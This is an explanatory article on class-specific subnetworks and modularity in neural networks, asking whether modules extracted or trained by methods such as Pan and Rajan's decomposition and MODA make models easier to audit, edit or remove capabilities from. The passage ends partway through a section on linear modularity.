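# Class-specific subnetworks in deep learning and whether they make models easier to audit, edit or control

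## What a class-specific subnetwork is and what it is hoped to do

A class-specific subnetwork is the part of a neural network that someone has identified as responsible for one of the network's outputs, such as the part that recognises cats in a program that sorts photographs. People also use the phrase more loosely for the part of a language model that handles one topic or ability, such as arithmetic. Developers choose a training procedure that sets a network's millions or billions of numbers, and the result is hard to inspect and correct. If the network could be divided into parts with one job each, a person could study one part at a time, repair a faulty one, or remove one that shouldn't be there. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *Seeing is Believing* that interpreting a network may become much easier if it can be split into smaller modules. Researchers disagree about whether networks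 can be split this way and how much it would help.

### Neurons, logits and transformer blocks

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

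A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories, or classes. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) write it as a function from an input to C numbers, called logits, one for each class. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. A class can therefore disappear from the answers even if its logit is well above zero, as long as some other logit is always higher.

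Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a later pronoun, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks compute, gives the two steps as h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h holds the current numbers at every position and some rescaling is left out. Each part adds its output to a running total, so researchers can study what any single part contributed. At the end, the model turns the total into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary,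 so predicting the next token is itself a classification with a very large number of classes. A dense transformer uses all its blocks' weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model has a learned router that sends each token to a few of many components called experts.

### Masks and ablation

A module is a part of a network (neurons, weights or directions) said to carry out one function largely on its own. Researchers mark out a module with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that records which neurons or weights they keep. They test it by ablation, which means switching the part off, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average value, and seeing what stops working.

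Masks can be learned through training. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They then trained only these probabilities on a narrower task, such as addition for a network that could add and multiply, with a penalty that favoured removing any weight the task did not need. The remaining weights formed the candidate module. If this module does only addition, the masked network should still add but fail to multiply. If addition depends exclusively on the module, inverting the mask to keep only the weights it had removed should produce a network that can multiply but not add. Csordás and colleagues warn that inverting the mask is suitable only when the functions share no weights.

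### Cats, dogs and trucks

Suppose a classifier has four hidden neurons, so called because they sit between input and output, and three classes. Neuron h1 has the value 1 when the image contains fur and 0 otherwise. In the same way h2 detects whiskers, h3 a snout and h4 wheels. The logits are:

- cat = 2h1 + 2h2
- dog = 2h1 + 2h3
- truck = 3h4 + 2.5

The 2.5 is a bias, so the network predicts "truck" whenever it detects nothing. A cat image gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and a dog image gives (1, 0, 1, 0).

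| Neurons left on | Cat image: cat, dog, truck logits | Answer | Dog image: cat, dog, truck logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 4, 2, 2.5 | cat | 2, 4, 2.5 | dog |
| only h1 and h2 | 4, 2, 2.5 | cat | 2, 2, 2.5 | truck |
| all but h1 and h2 | 0, 0, 2.5 | truck | 0, 2, 2.5 | truck |
| all but h2 | 2, 2, 2.5 | truck | 2, 4, 2.5 | dog |

The fur detector (h1) and the whisker detector (h2) are together enough to recognise cats, but either one alone gives a cat logit of 2, which is below the truck logit of 2.5. A search for the smallest part that recognises cats would therefore return both, and it would be natural to call the pair the cat module. Deleting the pair would stop the network from recognising cats, but it would also make the network classify every dog as a truck, because recognising dogs requires the fur detector too. Deleting only h2 would remove cats without affecting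 dogs. The part that suffices to recognise a class therefore differs from the part that someone can safely delete, and a better search for the sufficient part would not change that.

Csordás and colleagues allowed for this in their work on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each mask on nine of the classes, so it dropped only the weights that the missing class alone had needed. Removing those weights is the counterpart of deleting h2. When they removed the weights exclusive to "airplane", the network classified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

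The overlap of two modules is the number of units they share divided by the number that either of them uses. The cat module contains h1 and h2, and the dog module contains h1 and h3, so they share one neuron out of three and their overlap is 1/3. (Csordás and colleagues also divide by the size of the smaller module, which gives 1/2 here and would give 1 if one module lay wholly inside the other.) Deleting either module destroys both classes, even though the overlap is only 1/3, because overlap is a count of shared units and does not reflect how much depends on them.

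Neuroscientists use a stricter test called double dissociation, in which damaging part A harms function A but spares function B, and damaging part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as the gold standard for modularity. The whisker and snout neurons, h2 and h3, pass this test, but the full cat and dog modules fail it. Removing h2 leaves the network unable to identify cats but still able to identify dogs, and removing h3 has the opposite effect.

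The fact that deleting h1 and h2 stops the network recognising cats is less informative than it may seem, because deleting any of five of the six possible pairs of hidden neurons does the same. Careful studies therefore report a random baseline, the effect of ablating an equally large part chosen at random. Barez and colleagues ask for one when testing both necessity (remove the part and measure the loss) and sufficiency (remove everything else). They also score specificity, the harm to the target behaviour divided by the total harm to all the behaviours tested. Deleting h1 and h2 stops the network recognising cats and dogs but doesn't affect trucks, so the specificity for cats is 1/2. Deleting only h2 affects cats alone, so the score is 1. The general term for this quality is selectivity, the degree to which ablating a part harms its supposed function and spares the others.

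Ablation can also miss a cause. A truck image gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and a truck logit of 5.5. If the wheel detector is deleted, the bias keeps the truck logit highest, at 2.5. If only the bias is deleted, the wheel detector keeps it highest, at 3. Anyone who tried these deletions one at a time would conclude that neither component matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for such cases, in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. It treats their prevalence in neural networks as a deeper problem than ordinary statistical error, because several incompatible explanations can then fit the same behaviour.

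It also matters whether one counts neurons or weights. Csordás and colleagues prefer weights because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights. In the example, the weights from fur to "cat" and from whiskers to "cat" serve only cats, so deleting them stops the network from recognizing cats without affecting dogs. This achieves rather little, because the fur and whisker detectors still work and anybody could attach a new cat output to them. To exclude such results from their CIFAR-10 experiments, Csordás and colleagues held the mask on the output layer fixed and looked for exclusive weights only in the layers that detect features.

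### Wiring and function

So far "module" has meant a functional module, a part that does one job. A structural module is defined by its wiring, as a group of neurons with dense connections to each other and few to neurons outside the group. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) sorts earlier research into work on functional and structural modularity, and describes the relation between the two as unclear. Work on structural modularity has the same practical motive. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, reports that trained networks often divide into clusters more readily than networks with random weights, and suggests that dividing them this way could make them easier for engineers to interpret.

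Sparse connections between parts of a network are poor evidence that the parts do separate jobs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on recognising a group's own digit and on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so the groups needed to exchange roughly one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. A standard score of structural modularity, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), runs from 0 when every cross-connection exists to 0.5 when none does. They measured specialisation by how well a second network could read each digit from each group, by what ablating a group destroyed, and by how the groups' activations varied with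 each digit. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remain, specialisation was weak, and it rose steeply only close to the maximum. The networks were tiny, and specialisation also depended on how scarce neurons were and how separable the inputs were, but the results show that a network can have modular wiring while its functions are mixed across the modules.

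The toy classifier has one feature per neuron, but in real networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Barez and colleagues still consider this a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become mixed even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. A network with mixed neurons may still have modules, because a function may lie along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations. Researchers can switch off a direction without switching off any neuron entirely. Saha and colleagues therefore separate the question of how features share storage (superposition) from the question of whether one computation can fail while another continues (modularity).

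Some researchers look for circuits, which are small subgraphs of a network, made of components and the connections between them, that are claimed to carry out one task. The standard example in transformers is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, one attention head marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer uses these marks to find the token that followed the first B, and the model predicts C.

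### Matching the answers and matching the workings

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, the example used by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), can add in decimal or in binary, with gears or with chips, and show the customer the same total. A claim about a module can be true at one of these levels and false at another. Behavioural fidelity means that a module, or a set of modules, gives the same outputs as the original network. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the module is the mechanism the original network uses.

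Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as different sorting algorithms do, but may behave differently on inputs unlike those used to check them. For example, a replica of the toy classifier could compute the cat logit as 4h2, so that only whiskers count. It would still classify the cat, dog and truck images correctly, as the original does. But given a hairless cat with whiskers, with activations (0, 1, 0, 0), the original produces a cat logit of 2 and classifies the image as a truck, while the replica produces 4 and classifies it as a cat. Someone who inspected the replica instead of the original would miss this fault in the network people rely on.

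More testing would expose this replica, but it can't separate every pair of networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a network with feedback loops and a chain without any, whose outputs follow exactly the same probability distribution at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording a single internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

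A test score alone does not establish fidelity, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree about inputs near a decision boundary, where a slight change flips the answer. Lee and colleagues therefore require the modules, taken together, to agree with the original network in that region. They also require the modules to overlap little and to be smaller than the original, because otherwise the whole network would count as a perfect module.

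### The argument for modules

The practical hope can now be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The network has separable parts, each of which does one job.
2. People can find those parts.
3. The parts they find are the ones the network uses.
4. Working on one part leaves the rest alone.

If all four premises are true, people can inspect, change or delete one part without disturbing the others. Software engineers can often rely on something like this in programs they have divided up themselves, but for a trained network each premise needs its own evidence. Auditing, editing and removal do not all depend on the same premises.

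| Premise | Auditing | Editing | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | yes, though they may share neurons | at least one separate place to intervene | yes, a part exclusive to the target |
| Parts can be found | yes | yes | yes, including every duplicate |
| Found parts are the ones in use | yes | not always | yes |
| The rest stays unharmed | no | yes | yes |

Auditing means inspecting a part in order to check or predict what the network will do. The auditor changes nothing, so it does no harm that cats and dogs share a fur detector. But the part must be faithful, as the hairless cat example showed. A person must also be able to understand it, a requirement the four premises leave out, because even a perfectly separate part may be too large or too strange to interpret.

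Editing means changing part of what the network does while keeping the rest. Faithfulness is only partly necessary for this. Adding 1 to the cat logit corrects the mistake about hairless cats without changing any of the detectors or the results for the ordinary cat, dog and truck images. But it also changes the classification of a fur coat, with activations (1, 0, 0, 0), from truck to cat. The hard part of editing is preserving the network's other behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test. Knowing the true mechanism does not guarantee this either. Barez and colleagues stress that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate for a change.

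Removal has the strictest requirements. Developers usually define the goal with two datasets, a forget set containing the knowledge they want removed and a retain set on which the model should still perform well. The retained abilities must work without the deleted part, though that part need not be able to perform the unwanted task alone (h2 cannot recognise a cat by itself). The deleted part must also include every route to the unwanted ability, since a duplicate pathway would preserve that ability, as the bias did for trucks.

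Researchers hold four competing views on whether a network can be separated into parts for each class. Some think trained networks already contain a module for each class. Others agree that modules exist but look for them in directions that span many neurons. A third group thinks developers must build the modules in during training, for instance by gradient routing, which lets chosen training data update only chosen parts of the network. A fourth group thinks classes mostly use the same parts of the network and doubts that there is much to separate.

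## The view that a trained classifier already contains a module for each class

Programmers build large programs out of modules so that they can repair or reuse one part, such as the code that handles payments, without touching the rest. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) asked whether engineers could treat a trained neural network the same way. Suppose a developer has one network that reads the digits 0 to 9 and another that reads the letters A to J. If these were ordinary programs, the developer could easily extract the code for 0 and 1 to read binary numbers, add the code for A and B to the ten digits to read base-twelve numbers, or replace a faulty routine for 5. With neural networks, each of these changes meant collecting the right examples and training again.

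On this view, the logic for each class is already inside the trained network, mixed up with the logic for the other classes, and the remaining work is to untangle it. In *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) still start from the premise that networks learn class-specific modules implicitly, and ask whether those modules can be isolated and recombined.

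The best argument for the view starts from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which most image classifiers of the time used and which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron whose total is negative therefore passes zero to the next layer, and deleting it cannot change the answer for that image. If some neurons stay at zero for every picture of a 5, the remaining neurons are enough to recognise 5s. Different classes leave different neurons at zero, so each class has a working part of its own. This reasoning is sound, but it allows these parts to overlap to any extent, just as dogs and cats share the fur detector in the toy classifier.

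### Splitting a digit classifier

Pan and Rajan describe their three-stage method using two terms from software engineering. A concern is one thing a program does, and two concerns are tangled when the same code serves both. In a classifier, a concern is the ability to tell whether an image belongs to a given class.

To find the part for the digit 0, the algorithm runs up to 1,000 training images of 0s through the network, one at a time, and checks each hidden neuron's input to the ReLU. If that input is zero or less, the algorithm sets the neuron's bias and incoming weights to zero, along with most of its outgoing weights. It then runs the next image through the reduced network, so what remains at the end is roughly the wiring that all the 0s share. Because handwritten 0s vary a good deal, the shared part could shrink to almost nothing, so the algorithm stops deleting once only 10% of the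 weights into the output layer remain.

The resulting module classifies every image as a 0. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting an "if" statement and one of its branches from a program, so that the other branch always runs. To recognise a 0, a network must also be able to reject other digits, such as 7. In the second stage, the algorithm therefore runs images of the other nine digits through the network and restores weights to the neurons they activate.

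Pan and Rajan tried four methods for this second stage, and in their experiments the modules worked only when they shared a large part of their wiring. One method processed the other digits first and the 0s last, so the deletions for 0 removed most of the wiring for the other digits. On 14 of the 16 networks tested, this produced cleanly separated modules, with an average overlap of 0.14 or less, but they never classified more than about 23% of test images correctly, when guessing would get 10%. On the other two networks, the same method reached 96.27% and 83.84% accuracy, with overlaps of 0.45 and 0.54. The method that Pan and Rajan adopted restored the output weights of another class whenever the original network gave that class a probability above 50%. It lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points on average and left overlaps between 0.43 and 0.78.

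The third stage turns the module into a yes-or-no classifier. The module still has ten outputs, so the algorithm replaces the nine unwanted ones with a single "not 0" output whose weights are the average of theirs. The algorithm also merges neurons in the last hidden layer that feed only the unwanted outputs.

Pan and Rajan recombined the modules by running all ten on the same image. If exactly one gave a positive result, they used its class as the answer. If none or several did, they chose the class whose module gave it the highest probability.

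The experiments used four networks on each of four ten-class datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), the letters A to J (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST). The recombined modules lost 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average, and in 9 of the 16 cases they lost none. For the digit network with one hidden layer, accuracy went from 94.91% to 94.90%.

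The average understates the losses on two of the digit networks, which were 1.57 and 2.14 points, because a gain of 3.45 points on one letter network nearly cancelled them. That gain also means that the modules' predictions differed from the original network's on at least 3.45% of the test images. Pan and Rajan did not check agreement near the decision boundary, which Lee and colleagues would require. They also had no random baseline. In the cases without a loss, about 34% of the weights were zero, but these results don't show how well the networks would have performed with a random third of their weights set to zero.

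### Reusing and replacing the pieces

To test reuse within one dataset, Pan and Rajan took two modules from the same network and compared the pair with a new network trained on just those two classes. Each dataset has 45 such pairs. The modules did at least as well as the new network on 36 pairs of digits, 36 of letters, 31 of clothes and 23 of Japanese characters. On T-shirts and shirts, the modules scored 52.4%, barely better than chance, while the new network scored 84.7%.

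These successes are weaker evidence for modules than they appear. Comparing two of a ten-class network's logits and ignoring the other eight gives a two-class classifier, even if the network has no separate modules. Comparison with a new network is therefore the wrong test of whether the original was separable.

Combining modules from different datasets is a harder test, and the results were worse. Pairs of a digit and a letter scored 5.36 points lower on average than a new network, and pairs of a digit and a Japanese character scored 8.28 points lower. The base-twelve reader reached 83.40%, compared with 91.45% for a network trained for the task. Modules combined to tell the digit 1 from the letter I reached 57.0%, compared with 96.3% for a new network. The second stage gave the module for 1 the wiring to reject other digits, but the module was never trained to reject letters. Unlike a software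 module, whose interface stays the same wherever a programmer uses it, this module's ability to reject an input depends on which classes it was trained with.

To test replacement, Pan and Rajan replaced modules from networks with one hidden layer with the corresponding modules from networks with four. Accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 swaps and fell by 0.76 points on average. They had more success repairing a fault they had planted. They trained a digit network on 6,000 examples of every digit except 5, for which they used 500, and then replaced its module for 5 with one from a properly trained network. Accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%. This is the paper's best evidence for the analogy with software, since a local swap repaired a known fault. But the repair was made in a committee of ten networks, and the original network did not change.

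### Convolutional networks

The 2020 method works only on dense layers, in which every connection has its own weight. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Deleting a weight because one neuron was inactive would therefore delete it at every other position too. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, avoided this by leaving the weights unchanged and keeping a list of the output positions that a class does not use. They also loosened the deletion rule to keep any neuron that at least one image of the class activates.

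The tests used ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers) with 21, 33 and 57 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.77 percentage points. The drop was 0.1 points for one CIFAR-10 network and 6.7 for another, from 85.3% to 78.6%. Starting accuracies were low even for 2021, with the best networks scoring 46.3% on CIFAR-100 and 33.2% on Tiny ImageNet, so the method may not preserve accuracy as well in better classifiers.

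Modules still had trouble with classes from outside their original dataset. Combining a CIFAR-10 module with a CIFAR-100 module gave a result 12.06 points below that of a new network, and Pan and Rajan reduced the gap to 7.63 points by showing each module examples of the class it would have to reject. Rajan's research group has since extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process text step by step. According to lab-design's *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), adding a module to a translation model can give it another language. The group still makes the same argument for repair as it did in 2020, that engineers can trace a fault to a module and replace it.

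### One subnetwork for each ImageNet class

Wang, Hu and Su's *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (2019) came a year before Pan and Rajan's work and aimed to improve explanations and the detection of attacks, not to produce reusable parts. It also used far larger networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, which are standard classifiers that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

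Wang and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each channel of a layer (a channel is the set of neurons that respond to one pattern across the image). For each class, they trained the gates to reproduce the full network's probability that an image belongs to that class, while a penalty pushed as many gates as possible towards zero. Half the training images came from the class and half from all the others, so the subnetwork learned to reject other classes as well as recognise its own, and it did not need a separate repair stage. The team kept the version with the lowest loss among those below a sparsity threshold of 0.5.

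Similar classes had similar gates. Robins grouped with goldfinches, and French loaves with cheeseburgers and hot dogs. This suggests that the gates reflect something real about the network, but the same pattern would appear if related classes share some of its parts.

The first application was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a class's logit. Wang and colleagues computed the map from the class's subnetwork instead of the full network, and measured how often the highlighted region failed to locate the object in the photograph. With the simplest method, the error fell from 49.20% to 41.64% on ResNet50 and from 48.01% to 44.21% on VGG16. Across six methods and three networks, the subnetwork's map had the lower error in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were on ResNet50. In one of them, the error rose from 42.63% to 45.14% for Grad-CAM, which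 had been the most accurate of the six methods on the full network.

The second application was detecting adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. An existing detector measured how far an image's internal activations lay from the typical activations of the nearest class. Wang and colleagues instead computed those typical activations from the class subnetworks. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong one at the time, this change raised the score from 91.65% to 94.41% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.85% to 96.88% on CIFAR-10, but against another attack, DeepFool, it lowered the score from 83.93% to 82.44% on CIFAR-100. When the detector was trained only on a third, simpler attack, the change raised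 its score against DeepFool by 6.55 points on a dataset of house numbers and lowered it by 4.15 points on CIFAR-100.

On balance the subnetworks were useful, but it is harder to say whether this was because they were specific to their classes. Wang and colleagues compared them only with the full network and with other detectors, and a saliency map might become cleaner after removing any large set of channels. Computing the map for "fireboat" from the subnetwork for "schooner", or from a random one of the same size, would have settled this.

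### Training the network to separate

A neuron can be active for every cat image but contribute little to recognising cats, because its outgoing weights are tiny. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) criticises earlier methods, including Pan and Rajan's, on similar grounds, arguing that their activation rules measure a neuron's relevance to a class only indirectly. It proposes a better way to decompose trained networks. Other researchers concluded that the problem was the trained networks themselves. Modularizing while training (MwT) took two more ideas from software engineering, cohesion within modules and loose coupling between them, and turned them into training losses that act through masks.

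In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), Ngo, Hassan and colleagues criticised both approaches. They argued that ordinary training connects everything to everything, so modules taken from a finished network must overlap heavily. They also said that MwT needed extra mask-generating components that lengthened training, left dense layers undivided, and lost more than 40 points of accuracy when its modules were recombined, unless the resulting model was retrained.

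Their measurements support the criticism of already trained networks. They applied GradSplitter, which searches a trained network for the parts each class needs, to an ordinary VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The recombined modules were 94.7% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the whole network. But the average module contained 58.7% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 55.3% of the network's weights on average, or about nine-tenths of the weights in each. On CIFAR-100, the recombined modules were only 47.3% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the whole network. A better search might find smaller modules, but these results are poor support for the idea that each class already has its own separate part of the network.

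Ngo and colleagues' own method, called MODA, changes the training. It adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

L = L_ce + αL_aff + βL_dis + γL_com

L_ce is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The other terms are computed from the list of activations that an image produces in each layer. L_aff is low when images of the same class produce similar lists, and L_dis is low when images of different classes produce dissimilar ones. L_com is the average sum of the activations, which is low when few neurons are active. MODA measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which ranges from 0 to 1 when no activations are negative. Ngo and colleagues set α and β to 1 and γ to 0.3.

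In the toy classifier, a cat gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and a dog gives (1, 0, 1, 0). The cosine between these vectors is 1/2, entirely because both inputs activate the fur detector. The dispersion term L_dis therefore penalises the network for using that detector for both classes. The network could bring the term to zero only by no longer using fur as a clue or by learning separate fur detectors for cats and dogs. MODA in effect encourages the network to duplicate features it would otherwise share.

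After training, a neuron belongs to the module for a class if at least 90% of that class's training images activate it. A neuron that meets this threshold for several classes belongs to several modules. The table gives the average size of a module and the average amount that two modules share, both as percentages of the whole network's weights. The last column uses these averages to calculate overlap as defined earlier, assuming both modules are of average size.

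| Network and data | Module size | Shared by two modules | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.40 |
| VGG16, 100 random ImageNet classes | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.78 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 0.47 |
| ResNet18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.98 |
| MobileNet, 100 random ImageNet classes | 84.3% | 79.8% | 0.90 |

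Ngo and colleagues report overlaps "as low as" 1.4%, which is correct by their definition. But if a module has 2.7% of the network's weights and shares 1.4% with another module, about half its weights are shared. MODA therefore shrinks the modules much more than it separates them. On ImageNet, modules in two of the three architectures hardly shrank at all, and a ResNet18 module kept 98% of the weights, so it is almost the whole network. The classes may need to share so much because ImageNet's pictures are larger and more varied than CIFAR's.

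The sharing is concentrated in the early layers. In the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules share more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers, which detect edges and textures, and less than 0.15% in the last three. The classes therefore don't have separate paths through the whole network, but the later layers do separate by class when the network is trained to separate them.

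Across fifteen combinations of network and dataset, accuracy averaged 83.9% with ordinary training and 83.7% with MODA, though ResNet18 lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. Training with MODA took a third longer. In the replacement tests, Ngo and colleagues took weak versions of LeNet-5, a small older network, and replaced one class's logit with the output of a module from a VGG16 or ResNet18. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.04 points on that class and 3.52 on the other classes. These repairs involved more than swapping in a module, because they also needed a new layer, trained on the weak network's data, to bring the two sets of logits onto the same scale.

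### Modules that stay uncertain about other classes

Caso and colleagues train each module separately. Let C be the set of all classes and R the class or classes that one module should handle. For an image from R, the target is a probability of 1 for the right class. For any other image, the target is the same probability, 1/|C|, for every class. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities p are from the targets t:

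L = Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck. If the cat module gives a cat image a cat probability of 0.6, the loss is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. If it gives a truck image probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.14. The loss for a truck image is zero only when all three probabilities are 1/3.

A cat module shown a truck is trained to give cat, dog and truck a probability of 1/3 each. A more obvious target would be (0, 1/2, 1/2), meaning "not a cat", and Caso and colleagues compare the two in their slides. Papernotes' *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, a summary of the paper, explains why the uniform target works better. To express "not a cat", a module has to raise its outputs for dog and truck, which interferes with the dog and truck modules when they are all combined. This objection applies to every yes-or-no module, including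 Pan and Rajan's. With the uniform target, a module given an unfamiliar image adds the same amount to every logit, which cannot change which one is largest.

Caso and colleagues prune the module in a loop. They train it, delete the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the surviving weights to their initial values, and train again. The aim is to remove weights that the module's classes do not need.

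They report high accuracy on the target classes and "minimal leakage" to the others. According to Papernotes, a small MNIST network, before pruning, classified its target digits with 99.8% accuracy. On the other digits, its predictions had an average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 2.296. The maximum for ten classes is 2.303, so it gave all ten nearly equal probability.

You can combine the modules by adding their weights, number by number, to make a single network of the original size, or by running all the modules and averaging their logits. On MNIST, pairs of small pruned modules scored 99.1% with added weights and 99.2% with averaged logits. For a convolutional network the figures were 98.4% and 99.7%. Adding weights does not work well on harder data such as CIFAR-10, where Caso and colleagues recommend averaging logits.

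Adding the weights of two networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, but adding these modules does work. To investigate why, Caso and colleagues measured the loss along a path through weight space from one module, to the sum of the two, to the other module. If the loss never rises appreciably above a straight line between the losses at the two ends, the modules do not interfere with each other. As they added the ten Fashion-MNIST classes one by one, the loss stayed close to that line for most of the sequence, with mild interference in the last few steps.

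This method separates classes more cleanly than the others covered here, but it is far removed from the view it was meant to support. Caso and colleagues trained a cat module, using a loss designed to keep it from learning about anything else, rather than finding one in a finished classifier. Their success shows that a network can learn one class in a form that combines with others, but not whether ordinary training ever produces such a form.

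### What an auditor or editor would still need

Someone who reuses a module only needs it to give the right answers, but an auditor has to read it. The average MODA module for CIFAR-10 has only 2.7% of VGG16's weights, but VGG16 has about 34 million, so the average module still has some 900,000. Ngo and colleagues mention better explainability as a promise of their method but do not test it. Pan and Rajan's modules each kept about two-thirds of the original weights in the cases where accuracy held up, so an auditor reading a full set of ten would have more than six times as many weights to read as in the original network.

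An edit meant to repair a fault should be judged by whether the fault is gone. In their 2021 paper, Pan and Rajan illustrate repair with a case in which Google Photos labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing the label. They added a class of people and a class of gorillas to Tiny ImageNet and tried several repairs. Replacing the gorilla module with one from a better-trained network raised accuracy from 26.6% to 27.2%, while deleting the module lowered it to 24.0%. These figures are averages over all 202 classes, so they do not show how often the repaired network still classified people as gorillas. Pan and Rajan note that deleting the module does not address the misclassification.

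The reuse experiments come closest to removing a class. When Ngo and colleagues build a nine-class network from nine MODA modules, they effectively drop the tenth class, and the other nine keep their accuracy without further training. This supports training for separation. But most of the early processing for the tenth class remains in the shared layers, and accuracy on the other nine doesn't measure how quickly the network could relearn the tenth.

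Most of the networks were also tiny. Pan and Rajan's first networks had 49 neurons in each hidden layer and between 39,000 and 47,000 weights. The largest network in the MODA experiments had 134.7 million weights, which is small compared with current language models, and it sorted photographs into only a hundred classes. Ngo and colleagues leave transformers for later work, partly because transformers often use other activation functions. This is a serious obstacle, because a common choice, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), turns most negative inputs into small numbers instead of zeros. Few neurons then output exactly zero, so the argument that such neurons can be removed without changing the answer doesn't apply as it stands.

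## The view that modules exist but do not line up with neurons

Pan and Rajan, Wang and colleagues, and Ngo and colleagues built their modules out of whole neurons, channels or weights. Other researchers think these are the wrong units, because a network can keep two functions separate even when every neuron takes part in both.

Suppose a network processes films of moving coloured dots and stores the strength of the motion, m, and the strength of the colour, c, in two neurons:

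- neuron 1 = m + c
- neuron 2 = m − c

The next layer recovers the motion as half the sum of the two neurons and the colour as half their difference. If the motion m is 3 and the colour c is 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Deleting neuron 1 leaves 0 and 2, so the next layer computes a motion of 1 and a colour of −1. Deleting neuron 2 leaves 4 and 0, so it computes 2 for both. Either deletion corrupts both functions, so anyone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that the network has no modules. But motion raises both neurons, while colour raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. Subtracting the average of the two neurons from each one therefore removes only the motion and leaves 1 and −1. The next layer then computes a motion of 0 and the correct colour of 1.

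### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues use this idea to define three levels of modularity. They take the list of a layer's D activations, h, and multiply it by a D × D matrix Q:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The numbers in z_A should serve function A, those in z_B should serve function B, and z_res holds everything else. To ablate function A, they set z_A to zero and multiply by the inverse of Q, which turns the result back into ordinary activations. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

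- Unit-level modularity: Q may only reorder the neurons (a permutation), so each function needs neurons of its own.
- Orthogonal modularity: Q may rotate or reflect the activations, which preserves all lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I). The dots network is modular at this level.
- Linear modularity: Q may be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its strongest stretch to its weakest, stays below a limit.

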